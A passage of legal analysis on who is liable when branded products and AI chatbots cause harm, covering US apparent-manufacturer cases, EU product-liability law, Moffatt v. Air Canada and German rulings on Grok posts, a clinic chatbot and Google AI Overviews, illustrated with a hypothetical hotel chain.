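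The Massachusetts Appeals Court applied that exception in *Lou v. Otis Elevator Company* (2010). In October 1998 an escalator in a Chinese department store trapped and almost severed the hand of Kevin Lou, a four-year-old from Massachusetts. A joint venture in China had made the escalator under licence from the American company Otis. Otis had supplied designs, quality standards and manufacturing methods, its German subsidiary had supplied key parts, and Otis managers worked at the factory. Otis was the only name on the escalator. The jury awarded $3.35 million, the judge added $3.3 million in interest, and the appeals court upheld both.

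The judge had told the jurors that the mark must make Otis appear to be a manufacturer and that Otis must have played more than a minor, incidental or trivial part in designing, making or distributing the escalator. Otis objected that it could not be an apparent manufacturer because it had sold nothing. The court answered that comment d had narrowed the law. Before 1998, some courts had held licensors liable simply because buyers were likely to trust the mark, while others had excused any licensor with little involvement in the product. Comment d requires involvement, but not a sale. Caterpillar tried the no-sale argument a year later in a case about an excavator, *Anunciacao v. Caterpillar Inc* (2011), and the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts found that *Lou* undermined it.

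Nobody has settled how much participation counts as substantial. The New England Biz Law Update's *Trademark licensors potentially subject to strict liability* compares two cases on either side of *Lou*. Scotts was liable for a defective lawnmower after providing specifications, sending its own inspectors to the factory, writing the operating manual and issuing the warranty. Coca-Cola was not liable when one of its branded vending machines fell on and killed a user. It had set design criteria and tested samples, but only for appearance, energy use and refrigeration, and it left safety approval to the manufacturers.

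The Harbour chain would resemble Coca-Cola if it checked only the assistant's appearance, and Scotts if it also chose the model and tested the answers. As with vicarious liability, the awkward result is that a chain that works to make the answers accurate faces more exposure than one that only collects its fees. Here too, courts have generally declined to base liability on trademark law's quality control requirement alone.

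In *The Apparent Manufacturer Doctrine, Trademark Licensors and the Third Restatement of Torts*, Franklyn (1999) argues against treating sellers and licensors differently. Under comment c, a shop's logo is an implied assurance of quality that the shop may not disown, even when the label names the maker. A licensor's logo gives the same assurance to the same customer, who neither knows nor cares which company sold the goods. Franklyn concludes that liability should depend on inducing the customer's trust, not on selling the goods.

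His own proposal would make a licensor liable if it led consumers to believe either that it had made the product or that it had set the standards for making it. If a claimant showed that a reasonable consumer would have relied on the mark in this way, the court would presume that the actual consumer had, unless the licensor proved otherwise. Guests of a hotel chain like Harbour are more likely to hold the second belief, since few would imagine that it writes software but many would expect it to set standards for anything that carries its name.

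Franklyn responds to concerns about insurance costs by proposing a safe harbour, under which the licensor pays nothing if the actual manufacturer is solvent and the claimant can sue it. This makes economic sense but fits poorly with his main argument. If a licensor owes compensation because it profited from a customer's trust, the manufacturer's ability to pay should not matter. The safe harbour makes the licensor a guarantor for manufacturers that have disappeared, are bankrupt or cannot be sued because they are abroad. That guarantee may still be the most useful protection a brand owner can give a customer who has never heard of the vendor.

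### Europe: the name is enough

European law went much further than section 14. A 1985 Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law, made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It defined "producer" to include anyone who, by putting a name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on a product, "presents himself as its producer". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has interpreted those words broadly.

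The CJEU's *Keskinäinen Vakuutusyhtiö Fennia v Koninklijke Philips NV* (2022) concerned a coffee machine that caught fire in a Finnish home the day after its owner bought it. The insurer, Fennia, paid about 59,000 euros for the damage and claimed that sum from Philips. A Philips subsidiary, Saeco, had made the machine in Romania. Both companies' names were on the machine, and its mark of compliance with EU rules carried Saeco's logo and an Italian address. Finland's Supreme Court asked whether Philips could be liable as the producer only if it had also presented itself as the producer in some other way.

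The CJEU answered that it need not have. A company that puts its name on a product, or authorises somebody else to, gives the impression that it takes part in production or accepts responsibility for it. It uses its reputation to make the product more attractive, which justifies holding it liable. Consumers should not have to work out which company in a group made the product. They may claim the full amount from any producer, and the companies can divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The case then went back to the Finnish court to decide the claim.

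For a licensor, this differs greatly from American law. Otis lost because it had helped to run a factory, but under *Fennia* a licensor can be liable just for authorising the use of its name, even if it had no part in production. It has to protect itself by choosing reliable makers and requiring them in the licence to insure and reimburse it.

The CJEU's *Ford Italia SpA v ZP and Stracciari SpA* (2024) concerned a distributor that had not put any name on the product. A driver bought a Ford in Italy in 2001, and the airbag failed in a crash that December. Ford's German company had made the car and applied the badge. Ford Italia, the distributor, had identified the German company on the invoice. The court held that a supplier presents itself as the producer if the trademark on the product matches both the manufacturer's name and a distinctive part of the supplier's own. Such a supplier exploits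 the similarity to win the confidence that a buyer would have in the manufacturer. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Liability for defective products* (2024), explains that protection would be inadequate if distributors could refer consumers to a producer they might not know.

*Ford Italia* applies only to companies that supply the product, so sharing a name with a manufacturer does not by itself make a company liable. The case involved companies in the same corporate group, and the court did not have to consider a franchisee that uses an unrelated company's name.

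### Software joins the list

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into their own law. Claimants depend on that step because a directive alone does not give one private party a claim against another. The old rules still apply to earlier products, so a talking toy that reached the shops in November 2026 falls under the 1985 Directive, while an identical one that its maker first supplies in January 2027 falls under the new one.

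The new Directive keeps the rule about names almost unchanged. A "manufacturer" includes anyone who has a product designed or made, or who presents themselves as its manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it. According to *Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025), a commentary on *Ford Italia*, that ruling is therefore likely to guide interpretation of the new Directive too.

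The bigger change is that "product" now expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. A business that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name is therefore likely to count as the chatbot's manufacturer. If a defective component made the whole product defective, the company that made the component is liable too, so an injured person could also sue the developer of a faulty model. No company can exclude this liability by contract. An on-screen warning may still affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect, since courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product.

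The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for regulatory duties. Under Article 25, a company that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes the system's provider. For example, a recruitment agency would become the provider of a program for screening job applications if it bought the program and relabelled it as its own. The new provider takes on duties such as managing risks and keeping technical documentation, although it may arrange by contract for another company to carry them out. The original provider is no longer the provider of the relabelled system but must still cooperate with the new provider.

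An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The *National Law Review* reported the new dates that month. Answering questions about hotel refunds is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 25 would not apply to the Harbour assistant.

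Article 25 gives an injured person no right to compensation, but it could help them prove a claim. Under the new Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company that relabels a high-risk system without carrying out the provider's duties may therefore make a claim against it easier to prove.

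### Whether a wrong answer is a product

In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the CJEU had to decide whether bad advice can be a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, but told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction, and sued the publisher under the 1985 Directive.

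The court rejected her claim because it reasoned that the Directive covered things, not services, and that the advice was a service unrelated to the qualities of the printed paper. The false advice therefore did not make the newspaper defective in the way that poisonous ink would have. The court added that she might still have a claim under other rules, such as liability for fault.

The new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps this distinction. Under recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide the directive's interpretation, software is a product but "information is not", so the rules should not apply to the content of media files or e-books.

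A chatbot's answer is information, and a reader who follows it can be harmed in the same way as the woman with the horseradish. But software generated the answer, so the claimant could argue that the defective product is the program rather than the sentence. In the newspaper's case, a human author made the mistake and the printing presses worked properly. When a chatbot invents dangerous advice, the program itself makes the error, and the developer or deployer might have prevented it by designing the program differently.

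Recital 17 offers the claimant some support because it treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system. Traffic data is information, but it counts as a component because the system cannot perform its function without it. Similarly, a device built to give spoken answers depends on those answers.

A defendant would reply that the analogy would turn nearly every harmful chatbot answer into a product defect, and that the exclusion of information would then mean little for chatbots, where people now get much of their information. A court might settle on a middle position that covers products that act on information themselves, such as a pump that calculates and delivers a dose, and excludes those that only tell a person something. This distinction would be clear, but hard to defend for users who cannot be expected to judge what they hear. The CJEU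 has not yet had occasion to decide the point under the Directive, which is only now taking effect.

Liability is also limited, much more clearly, by the kind of loss. Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Under recital 24, purely economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. Lost earnings are covered if they result from an injury, but not if they result only from a false statement. American product liability law also generally leaves purely financial losses to other kinds of legal claim.

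### The lost refund and the talking toy

The Harbour traveller cannot recover the 600 dollars under any of these rules. If the hotel were in Spain and had launched its assistant in 2027, the assistant would count as software, and the hotel or the chain could well count as its manufacturer because of the name. But the traveller lost only money, so the claim would fail before a court had to decide whether the refund promise was information or a product. In the United States, the traveller would also face the problem that section 400 concerns chattels.

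Now suppose the chain licenses its name for a talking toy otter. A toy company makes it, a vendor supplies the voice over the internet using a developer's model, and the hotel sells the toy in the lobby. The box has "Harbour" in large letters and the toy company's name in small ones. The otter's battery overheats and burns a child.

The burn is a personal injury and the battery is part of a physical product, so the chain's liability depends on the name and on its part in making the toy.

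| Where the parents sue | Is the Harbour chain liable as the otter's maker? |
|---|---|
| An EU country | Probably yes, because it authorised its name on the toy |
| Washington | Possibly, if a reasonable consumer could take it for the manufacturer |
| Massachusetts | Only if it also took a substantial part in designing, making or distributing the toy |
| Michigan | Not under this doctrine |

The chain's best argument in Washington comes from Franklyn, who gives the example of a teddy bear with Coca-Cola's name on it. Coca-Cola has no special knowledge of teddy bears, and consumers often do not assume that the owner of such a mark made the product or set standards for it. Parents may likewise see the Harbour otter as a souvenir. The argument would be weaker if the box promised that Harbour had tested the toy for children. The argument would probably fail in Europe, because *Fennia* requires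 no sign of responsibility beyond the name.

The hotel is in a different position because it sold the otter. In most American states, the sale alone could make it strictly liable. Under the new Directive, a distributor is normally liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The parents might also invoke *Ford Italia*, since the hotel trades under the name on the toy. But the name on the car in that case was also its manufacturer's, while a toy company with a different name made the otter. A court would have to decide whether it is enough that the law treats the chain as a manufacturer.

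Giving the otter away would not help either company avoid liability, because the Directive covers products that a business supplies free of charge and section 400 covers gifts.

Suppose instead that the battery is sound, but the otter tells a five-year-old that the berries in the hotel garden are safe to eat, and they poison the child. The publisher's defence in *KRONE* is available, because the child was harmed by acting on a false statement. It should be less persuasive here, because the toy is made to talk. Under the Directive, a digital service is a component if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer presents it as part of the product, even if another company supplies it. Courts must also consider the needs of the intended users, and a five-year-old cannot weigh advice as a newspaper reader can. If courts accept this reasoning, the chain's name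 would make it liable for the otter's words, though not for the assistant's promise of a refund.

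## The Air Canada chatbot decision

Product liability does not cover the Harbour traveller's loss because it was only financial. Negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly making a false statement on which somebody reasonably relies, can cover such a loss. It was the basis for the decision in the best-known chatbot dispute so far, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars after the chatbot on the airline's website gave a wrong answer about refunds.

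### The 90-day answer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued, and Moffatt kept a screenshot of the answer.

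The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to an Air Canada page that contradicted it by excluding requests made after the trip. Nothing in the decision indicates that Moffatt opened the page. Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare was about 380 dollars each way, but there was no evidence that the representative mentioned whether passengers could claim it after travelling.

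Moffatt paid 794.98 dollars for the flight out and, on 16 November, 845.38 dollars for the flight back. Moffatt first applied for the discount on 17 November, a day before the flight home. Under the page's wording, the request for the return ticket may therefore have been on time, though the decision does not address this.

In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

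### The five elements

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a tort, but Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated the complaint about relying on the chatbot as an allegation of negligent misrepresentation. Rivers took the five-part test for that tort from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada case about a misleading job interview, and found that Moffatt met every part.

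| What Moffatt had to show | Why the tribunal accepted it |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | The airline was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline had admitted as much, and its own page contradicted the chatbot |
| Air Canada made the statement carelessly | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
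| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare |

The finding of carelessness has the weakest support. Rivers observed that Air Canada had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt behaved sensibly, but they are little evidence of how carefully the airline had written, tested or updated the chatbot. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about any of this. In effect, Rivers inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline did not explain.

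The inference was fair in this case because only the airline knew how its chatbot worked, and the correct rule was one click away on its own site. Applied generally, though, it would make a company liable for every wrong answer unless the company could prove it had been careful, which is closer to strict liability than to ordinary negligence. A company that submitted its test records as evidence might have a stronger defense.

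The type of chatbot also matters. An Air Canada spokesperson told the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine that the airline had developed it before generative AI was available (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*). Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots of that generation usually chose from answers that people had written in advance. If Air Canada's did so, somebody probably wrote the 90-day sentence or failed to correct it, and the mistake was much like a wrong figure on a web page. A company that deploys a generative assistant such as Harbour's can more easily argue that it took reasonable care.

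### How the tribunal reached 812.02 dollars

Moffatt had claimed $880. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 for tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost with taxes and charges, although the fare components in the decision do not quite add up to its totals. Air Canada offered no evidence of the bereavement fare, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the $380 that Moffatt remembered from the telephone call.

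Tort damages are meant to put the claimant where they would have been if nobody had made the false statement, and contract damages where they would have been if the promise had been kept. The award looks more like the contract measure, because Moffatt ended up with roughly the discount the chatbot had described. It also fits the tort measure if Moffatt would have applied for the discount in time when given correct information. But Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price, and did not determine what would have happened instead.

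The Harbour traveller can claim the full 600 dollars from the hotel if, without the assistant's answer, they would have booked a refundable room or no room. If they would have taken the cheap prepaid rate anyway, the assistant's wrong answer caused them no loss.

### Part of the airline's website

Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Read literally, that would also have excused it for information from its call-centre staff, which respondeat superior exists to prevent. Rivers noted that the airline had not explained the argument, and wrote in paragraph 27 that it was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase has been associated with the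 airline ever since, although it was the tribunal's reading of the defence and not the airline's wording.

Rivers answered that although a chatbot is interactive, "it is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

Later accounts sometimes change what the tribunal compared the chatbot with. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) correctly uses the case to show that a system can create liability by giving information, without taking any action. But it also reports that the tribunal refused to distinguish the chatbot's output from a human representative's statement, whereas paragraph 27 compares the chatbot with a web page. Under that comparison Air Canada was the only speaker, so the tribunal did not have to ask whether software can commit a tort or hold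 authority, as it would have if the chatbot were like an employee.

The decision uses neither respondeat superior nor apparent authority. It does not mention the airline's logo, and Rivers did not ask whether Moffatt had trusted the Air Canada name. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because Moffatt was its customer, and it was responsible for the chatbot's words because they appeared on its website.

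Apparent authority could have led to the same result. Matthew Hoyle, a barrister, made this argument on an email list for private law scholars. He argued that Air Canada gave the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers when it placed it on the site, as it would a human agent in a live chat, even if the chatbot were a separate legal person. Hoyle offered this only as a fallback, because he too saw the chatbot as part of the website.

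### The same chatbot on a travel agent's site

If Moffatt had found the chatbot on a travel agent's website, under Air Canada's logo, and had still bought the flights from Air Canada, the tribunal could have found the same commercial relationship and duty of care. But it could not have rejected the airline's defence on the ground that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, because the chatbot would have been part of the travel agent's. On the reasoning in paragraph 27, the travel agent would have been responsible for the chatbot's answer.

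Whether Moffatt could also recover from the airline would depend on how the logo got there. If Air Canada had supplied the chatbot for travel agents to display, the chatbot's answer would still be the airline's own statement. If the travel agent had built the chatbot and the airline had approved the use of its logo, Moffatt would need to establish apparent authority by showing that the airline had led customers to believe the travel agent could state its refund rules. That is plausible, since airlines rely on travel agents to sell tickets and explain fares. If the logo had been copied without the airline's permission, Moffatt would normally have no claim against the airline.

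The logo therefore matters only when the chatbot appears outside the airline's own site. Commenting on the ruling, Lucia Dorian of Pinsent Masons expected courts to start by placing the risk on companies that use AI tools, especially in disputes with consumers. She thought liability was more complicated when one company develops a tool and another uses it.

In a dispute between a Mr Chan and the booking site Expedia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Mr Chan had agreed to pay $3,977.72 for flights but Expedia had charged him $8,308.52. It ordered Expedia to refund the difference. The case involved no chatbot, so it shows only that selling another company's flights does not by itself protect a booking site from liability.

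The Harbour traveller is in much the same position as this imaginary Moffatt, because the assistant is on the hotel's website but under the chain's name. The Air Canada decision therefore helps the traveller against the hotel, but much less against the chain.

### A small claim with a large audience

The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles about 8,800 disputes a year and hears small claims for less than $5,000, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. Moffatt could enforce the order through the provincial court, but the reasoning doesn't bind anyone else. In a condominium dispute, a tribunal member described its earlier decisions as persuasive but not binding, even on the tribunal.

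Rivers decided the case on written submissions alone. An employee represented Air Canada, possibly because parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers, as Paul Daly, an Ottawa law professor, pointed out on the same email list. Daly (2024) doubted that small claims were an exception. No lawyer on either side therefore tested the reasoning that so many lawyers now cite, which also makes the airline's odd defence easier to understand.

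The airline also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. The decision is therefore not authority on what happens when a chatbot contradicts written terms that the company puts in evidence. A well-prepared hotel defending a similar claim would start with its written terms.

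The tariff might not have protected Air Canada. Enman-Beech (2024), replying to Hoyle, identified the relevant clause as rule 110D and doubted that it was part of the contract, because it conflicted with what the chatbot had expressly told Moffatt. He cited *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning*, a 1978 Ontario case about fine print in a car rental contract. He also suggested that the chatbot's answer might have led Moffatt to buy the tickets without first applying for the discount, which would support a claim even under ordinary contract law.

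Enman-Beech also wondered whether the airline's refusal to stand behind its chatbot could amount to fraud, since the refusal seemed to imply that Air Canada had not believed the chatbot's statements. The evidence does not establish this. Air Canada denied responsibility for the answer after Moffatt complained, and nobody showed that anyone at the airline knew or suspected the answer was wrong when Moffatt booked.

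Hedley (2024) opened the scholarly discussion five days after the ruling, calling it a "low-level decision" in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed", though he expected many similar cases. Barry Allan, of the University of Otago, wondered whether the airline had borrowed its defence from defamation cases, mainly English, in which courts did not hold Google responsible for search results produced without human intervention. If so, the comparison was poor, because those results reproduced what other people had published, while the chatbot was describing Air Canada's own fares.

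The central point had more support. Kelvin Low thought paragraph 27 "must be correct", since a company that chooses a technology to make statements should expect to answer for the false ones. A US federal appeals court had applied a similar idea in 1972, when it held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. In *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable* (*UBC Law Review*, 2025), St-Hilaire also classes the case as negligent misrepresentation.

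Air Canada said it would comply with the order, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. No later Canadian ruling appears to have applied the decision to another company's chatbot. Its influence has come mostly through articles, legal advice and risk management. The headline of PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the tribunal's decision as a message from "courts", and the article calls the chatbot's policy fabricated, although nobody established how the chatbot produced its answer. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) uses the case to work out which insurance policies might cover a customer's loss from an AI answer. It attributes the error to a failure to tie the chatbot firmly to the correct airline policy, which is plausible, but the tribunal had no information about how the system worked.

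Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, call the decision instructive but not binding in South Africa, where no reported case has yet dealt with an AI chatbot. They think local courts could plausibly adopt its reasoning, because South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation and the country's consumer statute prohibits misleading statements.

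Moffatt's claim also left open who pays when another company built the chatbot. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told the National Magazine that she expected a deployer would bring the developer into such a case and the customer would then try to sue the developer too. Canadian courts had not decided whether a developer owes a duty of care to a customer it has no contract with. The duty in *Moffatt* came from a commercial relationship, and the Harbour traveller has no such relationship with the vendor or the developer.

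## AI answers treated as the company's own words

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's answer because the chatbot was part of its website, and the tribunal did not have to decide who had written the answer. German courts have had to decide whose statement an AI answer is, because German law is much stricter about a company's own statements than about other people's statements that the company helps to spread. AI answers do not clearly fit either category, since no employee writes them and they often draw on other people's web pages. Between September 2025 and May 2026, courts in Hamburg, Hamm and Munich each held a company responsible for AI-generated text as its own. The name of the company or its product was easy to see in every case, but the judges relied little on it.

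### Responsibility before and after notice

A business whose reputation suffers from a false statement can ask a German court to order whoever is responsible to stop, without proving fault. Somebody who causes the harm by their own conduct is a direct interferer (*unmittelbarer Störer*) and is responsible from the start. Somebody who only contributes, for instance by hosting the statement, is an indirect interferer (*mittelbarer Störer*) and normally has to act only after learning of the problem. *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a note by the law firm SKW Schwarz, describes search engines and many platforms as usually being indirect interferers.

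Suppose a guest writes on a review site that the Harbour hotel has bedbugs, and it has none. The guest is directly responsible, but the site doesn't have to act until the hotel complains. If the site's own editor had written the review, the site would have been responsible as soon as it appeared.

The notice rule has been especially lenient for search companies. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that they have to act only after a specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. A search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot reasonably check all those pages, and people could hardly use the internet without search engines.

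The notice rule does not protect a company that adopts the content as its own (in German, *Zu-eigen-machen*). A company does this when it visibly takes responsibility for material on its website. Courts judge this from the point of view of a reasonable average user who looks at the whole presentation, and the Federal Court of Justice has told them to be cautious about finding adoption.

A logo can count towards adoption. In 2009 the same court held that Chefkoch, a German recipe site, had adopted recipes and photographs uploaded by its users. Chefkoch checked the recipes before publishing them, put its chef's hat emblem on the photographs, and required users to let it reuse whatever they sent. The emblem was only one of the factors the court relied on.

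### A post from the Grok account

In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user of the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. The list included the campaigning association Campact, with the remark that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a claim that an AI had made in a post on X, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but the company made no submission on the point, according to *Campact v. XAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court also rejected the idea that X users would discount the post because an AI had written it.

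The court explained xAI's responsibility in two sentences. xAI had to answer for AI-written posts because it operated the account, and by presenting them there it had "at any rate" adopted them. Adoption concerns other people's content, and it is hard to identify another person who wrote a Grok post. The court could have called the post xAI's own statement from the beginning, but the words "at any rate" meant it did not need to decide.

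The result is easy to defend, since readers normally take a post to come from whoever runs the account. But the order is a weak precedent because the court made it in interim proceedings without a hearing, and nothing in the order indicates that xAI argued about adoption.

### The clinic that blamed its chatbot

The defendant in the Hamm case offered a much fuller defence. It was a cosmetic treatment company in Recklinghausen whose managing directors work there as doctors under the names "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick". A chatbot on its website answered questions and booked appointments. In April 2025 somebody asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist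 training.

A consumer association sued the clinic under the unfair competition statute, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. The clinic replied that the chatbot's answers were not its conduct. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the error came from the question, the training data or a missing safeguard. It added that a vendor had built, configured and trained the chatbot, using only the clinic's web pages and FAQs, which did not contain the error.

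The Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026, on the assumption that all this might be true. It relied on a 2021 decision about software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. In that case, the Federal Court of Justice treated the company offering the software as acting through it, although no employee saw the individual contracts. The Hamm court treated the clinic as acting through its chatbot in the same way, because the clinic had decided to put the chatbot on its website. No further human decision about each answer was needed. The court considered the chatbot only a technical means of communicating with potential patients and found that the clinic had sufficient control over it.

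The judges looked for evidence of control in the clinic's response to the complaint. The clinic switched the chatbot off, then had it reprogrammed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, with a filter to keep that word out of the answers. The mistake could not recur, which the court took as proof that the clinic could limit what the chatbot told people.

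This is good evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot generally, but weaker evidence that it could have prevented this particular mistake, because a word is much easier to block once it has caused trouble. The court's main reasoning, however, did not require the clinic to have foreseen the mistake. A duty to guard against foreseeable violations applies when a third party, such as a seller on an online marketplace, may commit them. The court held that the chatbot was not a third party, so the clinic had committed the violation itself.

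The judges added that the clinic would have lost even under the more lenient test. Patients considering a cosmetic procedure obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the clinic advertised the specialist titles of its other doctors. It should have expected the question and tested the answer before launch.

Using a vendor did not shield the clinic from liability either. Under the German statute, a business is liable for violations by its employees and by others it commissions, which here included the vendor. The contractor rule in American and English law would have given the clinic more grounds for a defense.

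### Google's summary about a publisher

In January 2026, a Google search for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam". The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The system had apparently confused the publishing house with other companies. One page it cited was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishing house.

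The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through the online form Google referred them to. Three weeks later Google asked for more information. In court it argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, that the links made this clear to users, and that nobody had shown it an obvious violation. It also cited customer reviews complaining about the publishers' subscriptions and service, and said that the disputed text no longer appeared.

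LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, granted most of the interim injunction on 28 May 2026. It gave three main reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement. Google's system had answered the query in its own words, with its own headings and advice. The overview also contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other companies. Only Google, which had introduced the AI and offered it to users, could influence its algorithms.

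The judges then explained why the notice rule for search engines did not fit AI summaries. People need search results to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without a summary on top. Google cannot investigate every page it lists, but it can compare its own summary with the pages underneath without contacting their authors. The notice rule would also have left the publishers with very little protection, because they could not sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

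*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno's short commentary on the Oxford law faculty's blog, describes this reasoning as adoption. The judgment mostly rests on the simpler ground that Google's system made the statements itself. The court discusses adoption near the end, when it considers complaints that might have come from customer reviews, such as that nobody at the shop answered the telephone. It held that Google had adopted these complaints by using them to formulate statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews.

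The part of the decision that treats rewording as adoption goes further than the rest and is harder to justify. Almost every summary rewords its sources, so if rewording amounts to adoption, Google is liable for accurate summaries of other people's false claims as well as for false claims its own system invents. That would leave little of the caution that the Federal Court of Justice recommended.

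The judges were less strict than their main conclusion suggests. They were willing to consider a duty to check that began only when somebody complained, as the publishers had, provided that it was not limited to obvious violations. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that such a duty may matter more to search companies than attribution. A company that must compare a disputed summary with its sources after every complaint needs staff and procedures to do so, whether or not a court treats the summary as the company's own words.

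The court also gave Google less protection as a speaker than a person would have received. When it weighed freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation, it noted that an algorithm had produced the opinions and that they did not reflect anybody's conviction. Google therefore had to answer for the statement as its own, with little protection for expressing an opinion. These positions are compatible, because a company can cause harm with words that nobody there believes, but they leave AI developers worse off than newspapers.

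### The contrary decision in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused to treat the same kind of text as Google's own words. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews and Google's conversational AI Mode named its perfumes alongside cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The company argued that Google had used its trademarks, and that users would attribute the answers to Google because they appeared prominently in its search engine without a disclaimer.

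LG Berlin II (2026) disagreed. It reasoned that an ordinary user would see the AI answers as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create its own content, so Google had neither adopted the answers nor visibly taken responsibility for them. The court also found that Google had no decisive influence on the answers, which depended on what third parties had published and how well it matched the query.

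The facts of the two cases explain some of the difference. The Berlin dispute concerned trademark and competition law, and the summaries apparently reflected what the linked sites contained. In the Munich case, the summaries were false and went beyond their sources. A court could follow both decisions by holding Google responsible for what its system adds, but not for what the system accurately passes on.

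The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges thought users would regard an overview as a summary of search results even if it did not expressly refer to its sources, while the Munich judges thought it read as a complete statement in itself. They also disagreed about Google's control over the overviews. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* points out that Google chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers are structured and displayed. That argument is convincing up to a point, because Google chooses the system that writes a list of perfume imitations, though it probably does not choose which ones to list.

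Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because systems generate summaries dynamically from outside sources, and broad liability could encourage companies to block too much. Google raised a similar objection at the Munich hearing, arguing that liability could make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it had not substantiated this. Grünecker also cites an EU code of practice on AI transparency, which does not treat model providers as authors of every output. This is weak support, because a code about labelling need not settle who is liable to a person harmed by an output.

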